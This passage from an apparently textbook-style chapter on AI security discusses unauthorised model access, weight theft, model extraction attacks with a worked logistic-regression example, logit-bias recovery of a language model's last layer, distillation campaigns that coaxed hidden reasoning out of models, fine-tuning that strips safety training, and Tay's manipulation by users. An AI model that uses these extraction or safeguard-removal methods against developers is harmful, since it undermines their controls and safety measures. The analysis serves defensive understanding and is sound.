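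Machine learning researchers could fairly reply that permission checks belong to ordinary computer security, which is how Papernot and colleagues and the NIST catalogue divide the work. The division causes trouble only when a company relies on one field's defenses to do the other's job, such as using misuse monitoring to find unauthorized users. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated monitoring for misuse with a policy of retaining no customer data, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026). Such monitoring can catch someone who asks for an attack program, but an unauthorized user who asks for a web page looks like any other customer. To find that user, the company has to compare its accounts with the list of people it meant to admit.

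Input defences still matter when the permission check fails, because the model's training to refuse and the filters around it are then the remaining protection against an intruder's dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's September report, Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. A company that trusted its access list completely might leave such safeguards out, and a single contractor could then expose everything the model can do.

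### Stolen keys, resold accounts and a revoked partner

Others have used the same route with worse intentions. Anthropic describes criminals, whom it suspects of belonging to the extortion collective ShinyHunters, who stole API keys while breaking into companies. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify its account, so the criminals' requests appeared to come from a paying customer. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

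Resellers can provide access to models without theft. In *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, Feldman (2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT, although the American developers don't allow their models to be used in China. The resellers take payment in yuan and forward each customer's requests through accounts registered abroad. Anthropic asks for a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address at registration, according to ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. Since September 2025, it has also barred entities more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions. These checks apply to the account holder, so they don't screen a reseller's customers, who never open an account.

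In June 2026, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke SK Telecom's access to Mythos, and Anthropic complied at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, was among roughly 150 organisations that had joined Project Glasswing early that month. The request arose from concern about the Chinese semiconductor interests of the carrier's parent group. Unlike the April break-in, this was a dispute over who should have access, since SK Telecom had permission to use the model.

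Anthropic could revoke SK Telecom's access because the carrier only ever had the use of a model that ran on someone else's machines.

### What each degree of access allows

"Access to a model" can mean several things, with very different consequences. The mildest form is using an endpoint, the network address where a service accepts requests.

| Access | What the attacker can do | What the developer can still do |
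|---|---|---|
| Using the endpoint | Send inputs and read answers, within the service's limits and filters | Log requests, tighten filters, close the account |
| Fine-tuning | Train a private variant on chosen examples, without seeing the weights | Screen the examples, test the variant, delete it |
| Changing the served model | Alter the answers that every user receives | Compare the running system with a clean copy and restore it |
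| Copying the weights | Run, study and retrain the model on private machines | Take legal action, but little else |

Based on the published evidence, the Mythos group had the first of these. It could use the model for any task the model did not refuse, and could in principle have collected answers to train an imitation. But Anthropic could end the access by closing an account or correcting a permission.

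Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, and some developers sell it as a service. The customer supplies the examples, and the weights stay on the developer's servers. Even this limited access can be enough to remove safeguards, because a model's tendency to refuse comes from training and more training can reverse it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning interface, using ten harmful examples and spending less than 20 cents. Harmless examples also weakened the safeguards, though less.

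An intruder who can change the served model can attack its other users. The intruder might swap in altered weights, edit the standing instructions that accompany every request, or switch off a filter. At the marketplace, the intruder could make one seller's knives always pass. The same intruder may be unable to copy the weights out, because permission to write to a system is often separate from permission to send large files out of it. The four kinds of access therefore don't form a strict ranking in which each level includes the ones below it.

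An attacker with a copy of the weights can compute gradients offline, as with the marketplace's phone app, and send the official service only an input that already works on the copy. The failed attempts then never appear in the developer's logs. The attacker can also run the model without its safeguards. The developer's filters and account monitoring are separate programs that a thief has no reason to run, and further training can remove the model's own refusals.

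The main remaining obstacle is hardware. A model with 1.6 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1.6 terabytes, so it needs at least 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. A government or a large company can easily get that many chips, but a group of hobbyists on Discord would struggle to.

### Leaked weights and promises to guard them

The best-known leak of weights began, like the Mythos incident, with people who had legitimate access. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and gave copies to researchers who applied and agreed to a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not cut off access by closing an account. Within days, hobbyists were running the smallest version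 on laptops. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

These were small models by today's standards, and their developers had handed out the files deliberately. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, considered weights that a developer means to keep. They listed 38 ways to steal them, from bribing an employee to exploiting unknown software flaws, and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should probably stop:

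- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals who take opportunities as they find them.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders, such as ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million.
- SL4: the routine operations of the most capable state agencies.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of those agencies, with perhaps a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

They judged SL5 out of reach at the time and thought that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

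Developers now refer to this scale or a similar one. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities. In May 2025 Anthropic applied a stricter security standard, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard is meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. Its measures include requiring two people to approve access to weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

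The second measure is to limit the speed of outgoing transfers, which works because the files are so large. At two bytes per weight, a model with 1.6 trillion weights takes up 3.2 terabytes. A thief could send that out in about seven hours at one gigabit per second. At a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take about a month, giving security staff a much better chance of noticing it. The largest LLaMA model would have taken 17 minutes at the higher speed. Such a limit would not have hindered the Mythos group, though, because a login and an address are only a line of text.

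Laws also emphasise weights. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The incidents they must report to the state include unauthorised access to weights that results in death or injury, but unauthorised use of a model through its endpoint is not in itself reportable. Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to name the attackers that their security should stop, including insiders and criminals outside the company. A developer could keep these commitments and still have an incident like the one in April.

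In October 2026, researchers from Cathedral used an AI agent to get into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. They got in through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026) lists what they reached, including meeting notes, job offers and messages from sales, personnel and IT systems. Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before the researchers reported it, and that they had not reached source code or weights. If so, the separation between the office systems and the weights held, at least against an intruder who had less than a day. That is little evidence of how it would hold against an SL4 attacker with a year.

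### When the developer publishes the weights

Many developers release their models' weights for free. On 24 April 2026, three days after Bloomberg's story, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*, a newsletter article, points out that the US government cannot apply any limits it places on Mythos to weights that are already online.

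Everyone has white-box access to an openly released model from the first day, so it would be a mistake to assume that an attacker is limited to a few queries. The same is true of products built on such a model. If the marketplace had fine-tuned a public image classifier to recognise weapons, an attacker could download the original and use it to prepare pictures to try against the marketplace's version. The two models would differ, but the original would be a far better stand-in than a model the attacker had to train from scratch.

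The developer also cannot repair a published model. It can release a better version, but the old files remain on other people's machines, and anyone who prefers the flawed version can keep it. But openness helps defenders, because researchers anywhere can run worst-case tests on the real weights, whereas they need the developer's permission to test a restricted model. Most robustness results for image classifiers come from models that anyone can download. Whether that benefit outweighs the loss of control depends on what the model can do. An attacker gains almost nothing of value from full knowledge of a classifier for tiny photographs, while a model that writes working attack programs is dangerous even to people who never use it.

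Models inside phone apps, like the marketplace's, fall in between, since every customer receives a copy of weights that the developer may regard as secret. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021) examined 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that ran machine learning models on the phone. Of these, 41% did not protect their models, so anyone who unpacked the app could take the file. They also extracted models from 66% of the apps that did use protection, with fairly simple methods. Encryption has a basic weakness here, because the app must decrypt the weights before using them, on a device the attacker controls. Special hardware can keep the weights hidden during use, but it tends to limit the model's size and speed.

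Attackers can also unpack apps in bulk with modest resources. One of the criminals in Anthropic's September report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, decompiled them on ten rented servers and searched the code for passwords and keys. This criminal wanted logins, but model files are stored in the same packages.

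## Copying a model through its query interface

In model extraction, an attacker who can't steal a model's weights may be able to work them out, or build a model that behaves much the same, by sending ordinary queries and studying the answers. The queries don't have to cause mistakes, so a classifier that is never fooled by small changes to a photograph would be just as easy to copy as any other.

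### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression is one of the most widely used classifiers and the easiest to copy. It multiplies each of d features by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · x + β), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how much a customer who sees p can learn. The customer can undo the last step, because the inverse of σ is ln(p / (1 − p)). Each answer then gives a linear equation in the weights and the bias:

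w · x + β = ln(p / (1 − p))

There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 answers are enough, provided that no equation follows from the others. With two features the attacker needs three queries:

1. The input (0, 0) returns 0.5. Since ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, the bias β is 0.
2. The input (1, 0) returns 0.731. Since ln(0.731 / 0.269) = 1, the first weight is 1.
3. The input (0, 1) returns 0.269. The logarithm is now −1, so the second weight is −1.

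The attacker now has the whole model, p = σ(x₁ − x₂), and never needs to pay for another query. The inputs must be chosen with some care, because querying (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) would have revealed nothing about the second weight.

Rounding the probabilities barely helps the owner. With three decimals, the attacker calculates the first weight as 0.9997 instead of 1. Rounding loses more information when probabilities are near 0 or 1, where an answer of 0.999 could stand for any sum between about 6.5 and 7.6, but an attacker can avoid this by choosing inputs with probabilities near 0.5.

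Tramèr and colleagues tried this on models trained on public data sets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion. At Google's prices at the time, a copy would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, so copying a model would cost the same whether its owner had paid for a million labelled records or used a hundred.

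Neural networks are harder to copy because their equations aren't linear and can't be solved directly. The attacker has to search for weights that reproduce the answers, much as in training. For a small network with 2,225 unknown weights, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.99% of random inputs. Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of simple tests, have no smooth probability to solve for. The researchers instead used distinctive confidence values to identify which branch an input had reached, and varied one feature at a time until the value changed.

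They also attacked two commercial services, copying models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying two logistic regressions at Amazon took 650 and 1,485 queries and less than three minutes each. Copying two decision trees at BigML took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies matched their originals on every input tested.

An obvious defense is to return only the label. Tramèr and colleagues found that extraction then took up to 100 times as many queries for some types of model, but their copies still matched the original on more than 99% of inputs. The model behind the marketplace's website, which returns only "accepted" or "rejected", is therefore harder to copy than one behind a service that returns "weapon, 0.93", but an attacker could still copy it.

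An attacker can also use a copy to carry out other attacks. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, extracted a model that recognised the faces of 40 people. An earlier method could reconstruct those faces from the model's answers, but it needed about 800,000 queries for all 40. Extracting the model took 41,216 queries, and the researchers could then use the copy to reconstruct the faces offline. A copy of a spam or malware filter can also help an attacker evade the original.

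Equation-solving attacks don't scale to the largest models. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, reports that they need one to four queries per weight, and the attacker must already know the architecture. For a model with 1.6 trillion weights, even one query per weight would take about 50 years at a thousand queries a second, and no known method can solve the resulting system of equations.

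### Training a local copy

An attacker who only wants to fool a classifier doesn't need its exact weights. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a rough local copy, which they called a substitute, and used it to prepare their attacks.

The researchers assumed an attacker who sees only labels, has no large training set and doesn't know the target's architecture. They sent the target a small set of pictures of handwritten digits and trained a substitute network on the labels it returned. They then used the substitute's gradients to make a new picture from each old one, changing the pixels in the direction that most affected the substitute's answer, and sent the new pictures to the target for labelling. These pictures showed where the target's answer switched from one digit to another, which random noise had failed to do. Each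 round doubled the set, so 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad became 6,400 after six rounds.

Finally, they made adversarial examples on the substitute, mainly with the fast gradient sign method, and sent them to the real services. A model hosted by MetaMind, an online deep learning service, misclassified 84.24% of them. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. In the MetaMind test, the substitute classified only 81.20% of ordinary digits correctly, against 94.97% for the target, but the attack only required its decision boundaries to roughly match the target's.

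This experiment supplies what Harshith and colleagues assumed when they appealed to transferability. The attack also defeats gradient masking, because the attacker uses the substitute's gradients instead of the target's. But the experiment is old, and its percentages are a poor guide to a modern service because the targets were small models that the researchers had trained in their own accounts.

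The changes weren't especially subtle either. The MetaMind figure is for ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the limit in today's standard CIFAR-10 test. People would notice that much noise, though they could still read a digit through it. In a test on a local model, reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.25 cut the share of examples that transferred from 85.22% to 22.35%. The substitute's architecture also mattered. At ε = 0.4, the success rate was 75.74% when the substitute had the same design as the target, and between 43% and 66% for eight other designs. Papernot and colleagues describe this influence as limited, which seems to understate it.

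Whether such an attack is practical depends on how many queries it needs. At ten uploads a day, one marketplace seller would need 640 days to collect 6,400 labels, while a seller with 64 accounts would need ten days. Papernot and colleagues also described slowing the doubling by extending only a fixed number of pictures in each later round. If the attacker extended only 400 per round after the third, the total would fall to 2,000 labels.

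### One layer of a production language model

For years, exact extraction worked only on small models. Then Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered a complete layer of language models that OpenAI sold to the public (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token after a prompt p, it first computes a list of h numbers, g(p), and its last layer turns these into a score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

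z = W · g(p)

W is a matrix with l rows and h columns. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h is usually a few thousand, so the scores can't all vary independently. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had three tokens, every list of scores would lie on one plane in three-dimensional space, and an attacker could work out the plane from a few answers. For a real model, the attacker collects slightly more than h lists of scores and uses a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, to find h, the number of independent directions among them. For an open model with h = 2,048, the method gave 2,047.

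The same calculation gives W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix G. Multiplying W by G and the hidden numbers by the inverse of G leaves every score unchanged, so an attacker can't distinguish the two versions by querying the model.

No commercial service returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's service returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, a feature called logit bias. The researchers raised the scores of different tokens in turn to bring each one into the top five, then used the results to reconstruct the full list.

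The researchers recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, and found that the hidden dimension, h, was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. OpenAI confirmed both sizes. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found only h, which they kept secret at OpenAI's request. They estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for another. They had OpenAI's permission for the experiment and deleted the data afterwards.

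The stolen matrix is a small part of the model. In the largest LLaMA model, with a vocabulary of 32,000 and h = 8,192, the corresponding matrix holds about 0.4% of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing it and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath, because the computations there aren't linear. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looks one layer deeper but infers only the presence of a bottleneck there, not the weights.

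OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Each available defence has a drawback. Removing logit bias would stop the published attack, but customers use the feature to control what a model writes. Forbidding customers from using logit bias and requesting probabilities in the same query keeps both features but makes the attack only about ten times more expensive. Limiting the number of logit-bias queries per prompt requires the provider to record everyone's queries and pool the records across accounts, which creates a privacy risk.

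Carlini and colleagues did not settle whether exact extraction is more dangerous than distillation, which copies a model's abilities but not its weights. The large campaigns that American developers have described since then all relied on distillation.

### Distillation through thousands of accounts

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

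L = −Σ log q(t_k | x, t₁ … t_(k−1))

Here q is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. The student's weights will differ from the teacher's, and its architecture may be quite different too. The student learns to answer like the teacher on the kinds of prompt the developer has collected, so a developer who wants a good programming model collects the teacher's answers to programming prompts.

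Distillation is an ordinary technique. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, mentions that Black Forest Labs distilled its own premium image generator into smaller models, and that OpenAI sells distillation tools to business customers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes legitimate from adversarial distillation by whether it was permitted.

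In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distillation attacks involving more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) recounts that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of running an even larger campaign between 22 April and 5 June. CyberScoop, a security news site, gives the figures for the Alibaba campaign.

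| Company accused by Anthropic | Exchanges with Claude | What it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Replication of the model's abilities, in one security executive's view |

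According to Anthropic, the companies went through resellers of the kind described earlier. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

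The US government broadened the accusation on 8 September. A joint advisory from three federal security agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the agencies, the companies gained access through the model developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, intermediaries that hide the user's identity, gray-market resellers known as "transfer stations", and premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among programmers.

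OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published three weeks later, describes attempts to obtain protected reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the service hides most of it from the customer. This reasoning is valuable to a rival training a student model, because the answer to a hard mathematical problem may be a single number, while the reasoning has thousands of tokens to learn from. OpenAI writes that the operators manipulated the model into repeating hidden reasoning where they could read it, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

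The campaign grew quickly. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw the first activity on 1 July and counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By the time it stopped the operation on 28 July, it had identified 15,000 users. OpenAI banned accounts, tightened its sign-up checks and fixed the flaw. It also warned that other developers' models had the same weakness.

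### Query limits and detection

A query limit on each account does little against someone with thousands of accounts. If Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges were spread evenly over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, each account sent about 26 a day, no more than an office worker might send. The July campaign against OpenAI averaged four prompts per user at its reported peak.

Reading individual prompts doesn't help much either. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis with the reasoning spelled out. Many honest customers might send such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts that share payment methods and timing. Anthropic has therefore built classifiers and what it calls behavioural fingerprinting to find groups of accounts that act together. But Just Security, a legal and policy journal, reports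 that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers look for unusual prompts, accounts and networks, including new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could generate. They also recommend that developers compare findings with cloud providers and other developers, since a campaign spread over five services may look small on each. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes such an arrangement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

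The agencies also recommend altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, too subtly for them to notice, so that the data they collect is less useful. This could work well against a real campaign, because the distiller can't easily tell which of a million answers are bad. It is also the most worrying of the three measures, because an honest customer who sends many similar prompts could be flagged by mistake and get worse answers without warning or a chance to object.

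OpenAI has concentrated on hiding the reasoning. It published *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November, and O'Shei (2026) reports the main result in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. In OpenAI's own test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. If those rates applied to the 16,000 prompts of late July, successes would fall from about 8,600 to 32. A fixed test can't measure how real attackers will adapt to the new defences, though.

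OpenAI also found that student models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries, which supports hiding that reasoning. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them, because the reasoning often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Hiding it therefore makes a model harder for rivals to copy but also harder for customers to supervise, and both matter for security.

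Opinions differ on whether any of this can succeed. Uren's title is pessimistic, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that technology could help solve the problem (Semafor, *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, 2026). Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. A developer could probably stop most distillation by checking every customer's identity and selling only to a few, but it would lose much of its business.

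### How strong the attribution is

China's government denies the accusations. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that, after the September advisory, the Commerce Ministry called them groundless and described distillation as a normal technical and commercial matter. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry had first replied in July, to the charge that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* summarises that statement as a flat denial that Chinese companies had distilled American models and an argument that the practice is widespread in both countries. Both could be true, but the ministry was defending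 conduct that it also said had not happened.

Moonshot didn't answer CyberScoop's request for comment in July. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that the Foreign Ministry's reply in September didn't address the charges against particular companies or the account of how they routed their requests. Outsiders therefore have only one detailed version of events, though silence isn't an admission, especially from a company facing possible sanctions.

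Anthropic has explained its reasoning better than the other accusers. It connected accounts to companies through internet addresses, technical details of the requests and shared infrastructure, and in some cases other firms had seen the same actors. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's published product plans. This evidence would be persuasive if outsiders could examine it, but Anthropic hasn't published the records. Anthropic also has its own interests, since it competes with these companies and uses the findings to defend export controls it has long supported.

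OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but says it doesn't know whether all the activity was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI's post contains no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI told him it was withholding details for security reasons.

The government advisory ought to carry more weight, since intelligence agencies can collect evidence that companies can't, but some of its details are puzzling. It dates DeepSeek's collection for the R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, and R1's release to early 2025. Yet it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as source models, and they came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models and been careless with the dates, but the account can't be right as written. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b as a source for Moonshot,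 which would have needed no unauthorised access to distil it because OpenAI had released the weights for anyone to use. These errors don't clear either company, but they are a reason not to treat every entry as established.

Outside researchers have looked for traces of American models in the behaviour of open-weight ones. Such traces are weak evidence of copying, because text written by Claude and ChatGPT is common on the web, and a model trained on it can resemble them even if its developer never queried them. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes a researcher who cautions that "there's no proof".

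Even if the attribution were certain, it wouldn't show how much the accused companies gained. The agencies infer from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development, but the volumes alone don't support that for every company. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total 150 million tokens, about 0.001% of the 14.8 trillion on which the company says it trained V3. However, volume is a poor measure of value, because the later stages of training use far fewer examples and depend heavily on their quality. Anthropic's figure also covers only the traffic it detected on its own models. The public evidence makes large-scale collection by some of these companies seem likely, but it doesn't prove that their models mostly depend on it.

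### Attack or breach of contract

People disagree about whether unauthorised distillation counts as an attack. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, places Anthropic's accusation in a long-running argument over the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

The case for calling it a breach of contract is that the customer asks questions, pays for the answers and then uses them in a way the seller forbids. The model works as intended, and nobody takes its weights. The prohibition comes from the seller's terms, which the seller could have written differently. Developers also have a commercial reason to call it theft. Politics can also shape the definition. The one CNAS uses covers only extraction for a foreign adversary or for entities under that adversary's jurisdiction, so it would exclude an American startup that did the same thing to an American developer.

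However, the methods resemble an attacker's, because using thousands of false accounts, hiding locations and replacing banned users are all ways to defeat controls. Anthropic also argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as building biological weapons.

The legal category of the copying matters little when designing a defence, because the developer has to plan for a patient customer with thousands of accounts in any case. It matters a great deal when deciding on a punishment. A company that buys access in its own name and trains a rival model on the answers has broken a contract. One that registers thousands of accounts under false identities has also deceived the seller, which looks like fraud. The operators of the July campaign against OpenAI went further still, exploiting a flaw to obtain reasoning that the service withheld from every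 customer.

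## Tay and later chatbots that learn from their users

Queries can also change a model if its developer keeps training it on what users send. Harshith and colleagues gave one example of this route before setting it aside: Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages on Twitter within hours of its launch in 2016. The evidence for the usual account, that users corrupted Tay by teaching it, is weaker than the story's fame suggests. Recent experiments on other systems provide better evidence about this route.

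### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, on 23 March 2016. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), its XiaoIce chatbot was already popular in China, and the company wanted to see whether one would work in a very different culture. Before the launch, Microsoft built filters, ran user studies and stress-tested Tay. It chose Twitter because it expected Tay to improve by talking with many people.

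Tay was soon posting tweets that praised Hitler and insulted feminists. It signed off shortly after midnight, about 16 hours after it started. According to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), it had posted more than 96,000 tweets by then, which is roughly 100 a minute. Microsoft deleted many of the worst tweets on 24 March and apologised on 25 March. On 30 March it accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Fortune (2016) reported that the bot got stuck in a loop, tweeting several times a second to tell itself and several other accounts to take a rest, before its profile went private.

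Microsoft gave differing explanations of what went wrong with Tay. In a statement from 24 March, it described Tay as a machine learning project and said that "as it learns" some of its responses were inappropriate. In another statement, quoted in DW's *A racist machine*, it blamed users who had worked together to abuse "Tay's commenting skills". In its apology, Microsoft described a coordinated attack on "a vulnerability in Tay" and a "critical oversight", but it didn't identify the vulnerability and never published the mechanism.

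### Learning or echoing

Tay had a "repeat after me" function that required no learning. A user typed the phrase, Tay agreed, the user typed a sentence, and Tay posted it. Anyone could then screenshot only the last tweet, which looked like the bot's own opinion. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest came from this function.

In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), a security blogger went further and argued that users had dictated to Tay and taught it nothing. The blogger claims to have analysed tens of thousands of tweets and found that dictation was almost always the cause. Counts would make this strong evidence, but the blogger posted only what the article calls a small non-random sample.

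In *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, looked for the origin of the command and pointed to ALICE, an old open-source chatbot. ALICE works from hand-written rules that each pair a phrase with a reply, and one of them returns whatever follows "repeat this". However, when Thomas typed "repeat after me" into the public version of ALICE, it answered with three dots. His conclusion that Tay used ALICE's rules or similar ones is a reasonable guess, but the flyingpenguin article is wrong to call it "scientific proof".

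Tay did not only repeat what users dictated. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Washington Times (2016) reported that when someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered, "It was made up." Tay's makers had also advertised its ability to learn. Walker (2016) quotes a Tay developer telling BuzzFeed on launch day, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets".

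But Tay need not have learned an unprompted answer that day. Microsoft had built the bot from public data and from material written by a staff that included improvisational comedians, so Tay could have associated Hitler with atheism from launch. Its opinions also didn't drift steadily in one direction. Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cancer" and also posted "i love feminism now". Hostile and friendly users could produce that mixture by teaching a learning system opposing views, but so could a system that learned nothing and picked its phrases from a varied collection. Microsoft could settle the matter from its records by asking the morning and evening versions of Tay the same neutral question.

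At the time, Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* said it was unclear how much Tay had learned. MIT Technology Review blamed a training set of nasty tweets, but added that repeated comments seemed to have caused some of the trouble. On the public evidence, Tay was echoing users in many of its worst posts, but it is still unclear whether users also changed its later answers.

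MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that an American research organisation maintains and security teams consult, lists the case without qualification as "Tay Poisoning", an incident caused by 4chan users. In its account, they used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's dataset, and Tay then repeated the abuse unprompted to innocent users. It classes the central step under a technique that MITRE's *Poison Training Data* defines as modifying a model's training data or labels. Repeating a sentence on command does not modify either, so the classification is right only if the dictated sentences later entered Tay's training data. Microsoft's apology, which MITRE cites, contains nothing about that, so the case is doubtful as an example of a real poisoning incident.

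The two faults need different repairs. If Tay only echoed users, the attack was exploratory in the terms of Barreno and colleagues, because the program was following one of its rules. Microsoft could have fixed this by deleting the rule or filtering Tay's posts. Restoring the previous day's copy would not have helped, because that copy had the same rule. If Tay learned from users, the attack was causative. Deleting the rule would have left the learned behaviour in place, so Microsoft would have needed an earlier copy and some control over what went into training. Tay may have had both faults, in which case neither repair would have been enough on its own.

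### How repeated messages move an estimate

Since Tay's algorithm is unknown, a simpler learner has to illustrate how online learning can go wrong. Suppose a chatbot keeps an estimate m of how much its users like a certain film, from 0 (hate it) to 1 (love it). After each message expressing an opinion x, it updates the estimate:

m ← m + η(x − m)

The step size η is 0.01, so each message moves the estimate 1% of the way towards the opinion in it. If the estimate starts at 0 and every message has x = 1, the distance left after n messages is 0.99ⁿ. This distance is 0.366 after 100 messages, so the estimate has moved about 63% of the way. After 230 messages it has moved 90%. No single message moves the estimate by more than 0.01, so an alarm for sudden jumps would not go off.

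Honest messages move the estimate back toward 0. If attackers send a fifth of all messages, mixed at random with honest ones at 0, the estimate settles at around 0.2. If the same attackers all write at once, they can push it much further for a short time, which is long enough for someone to take a screenshot.

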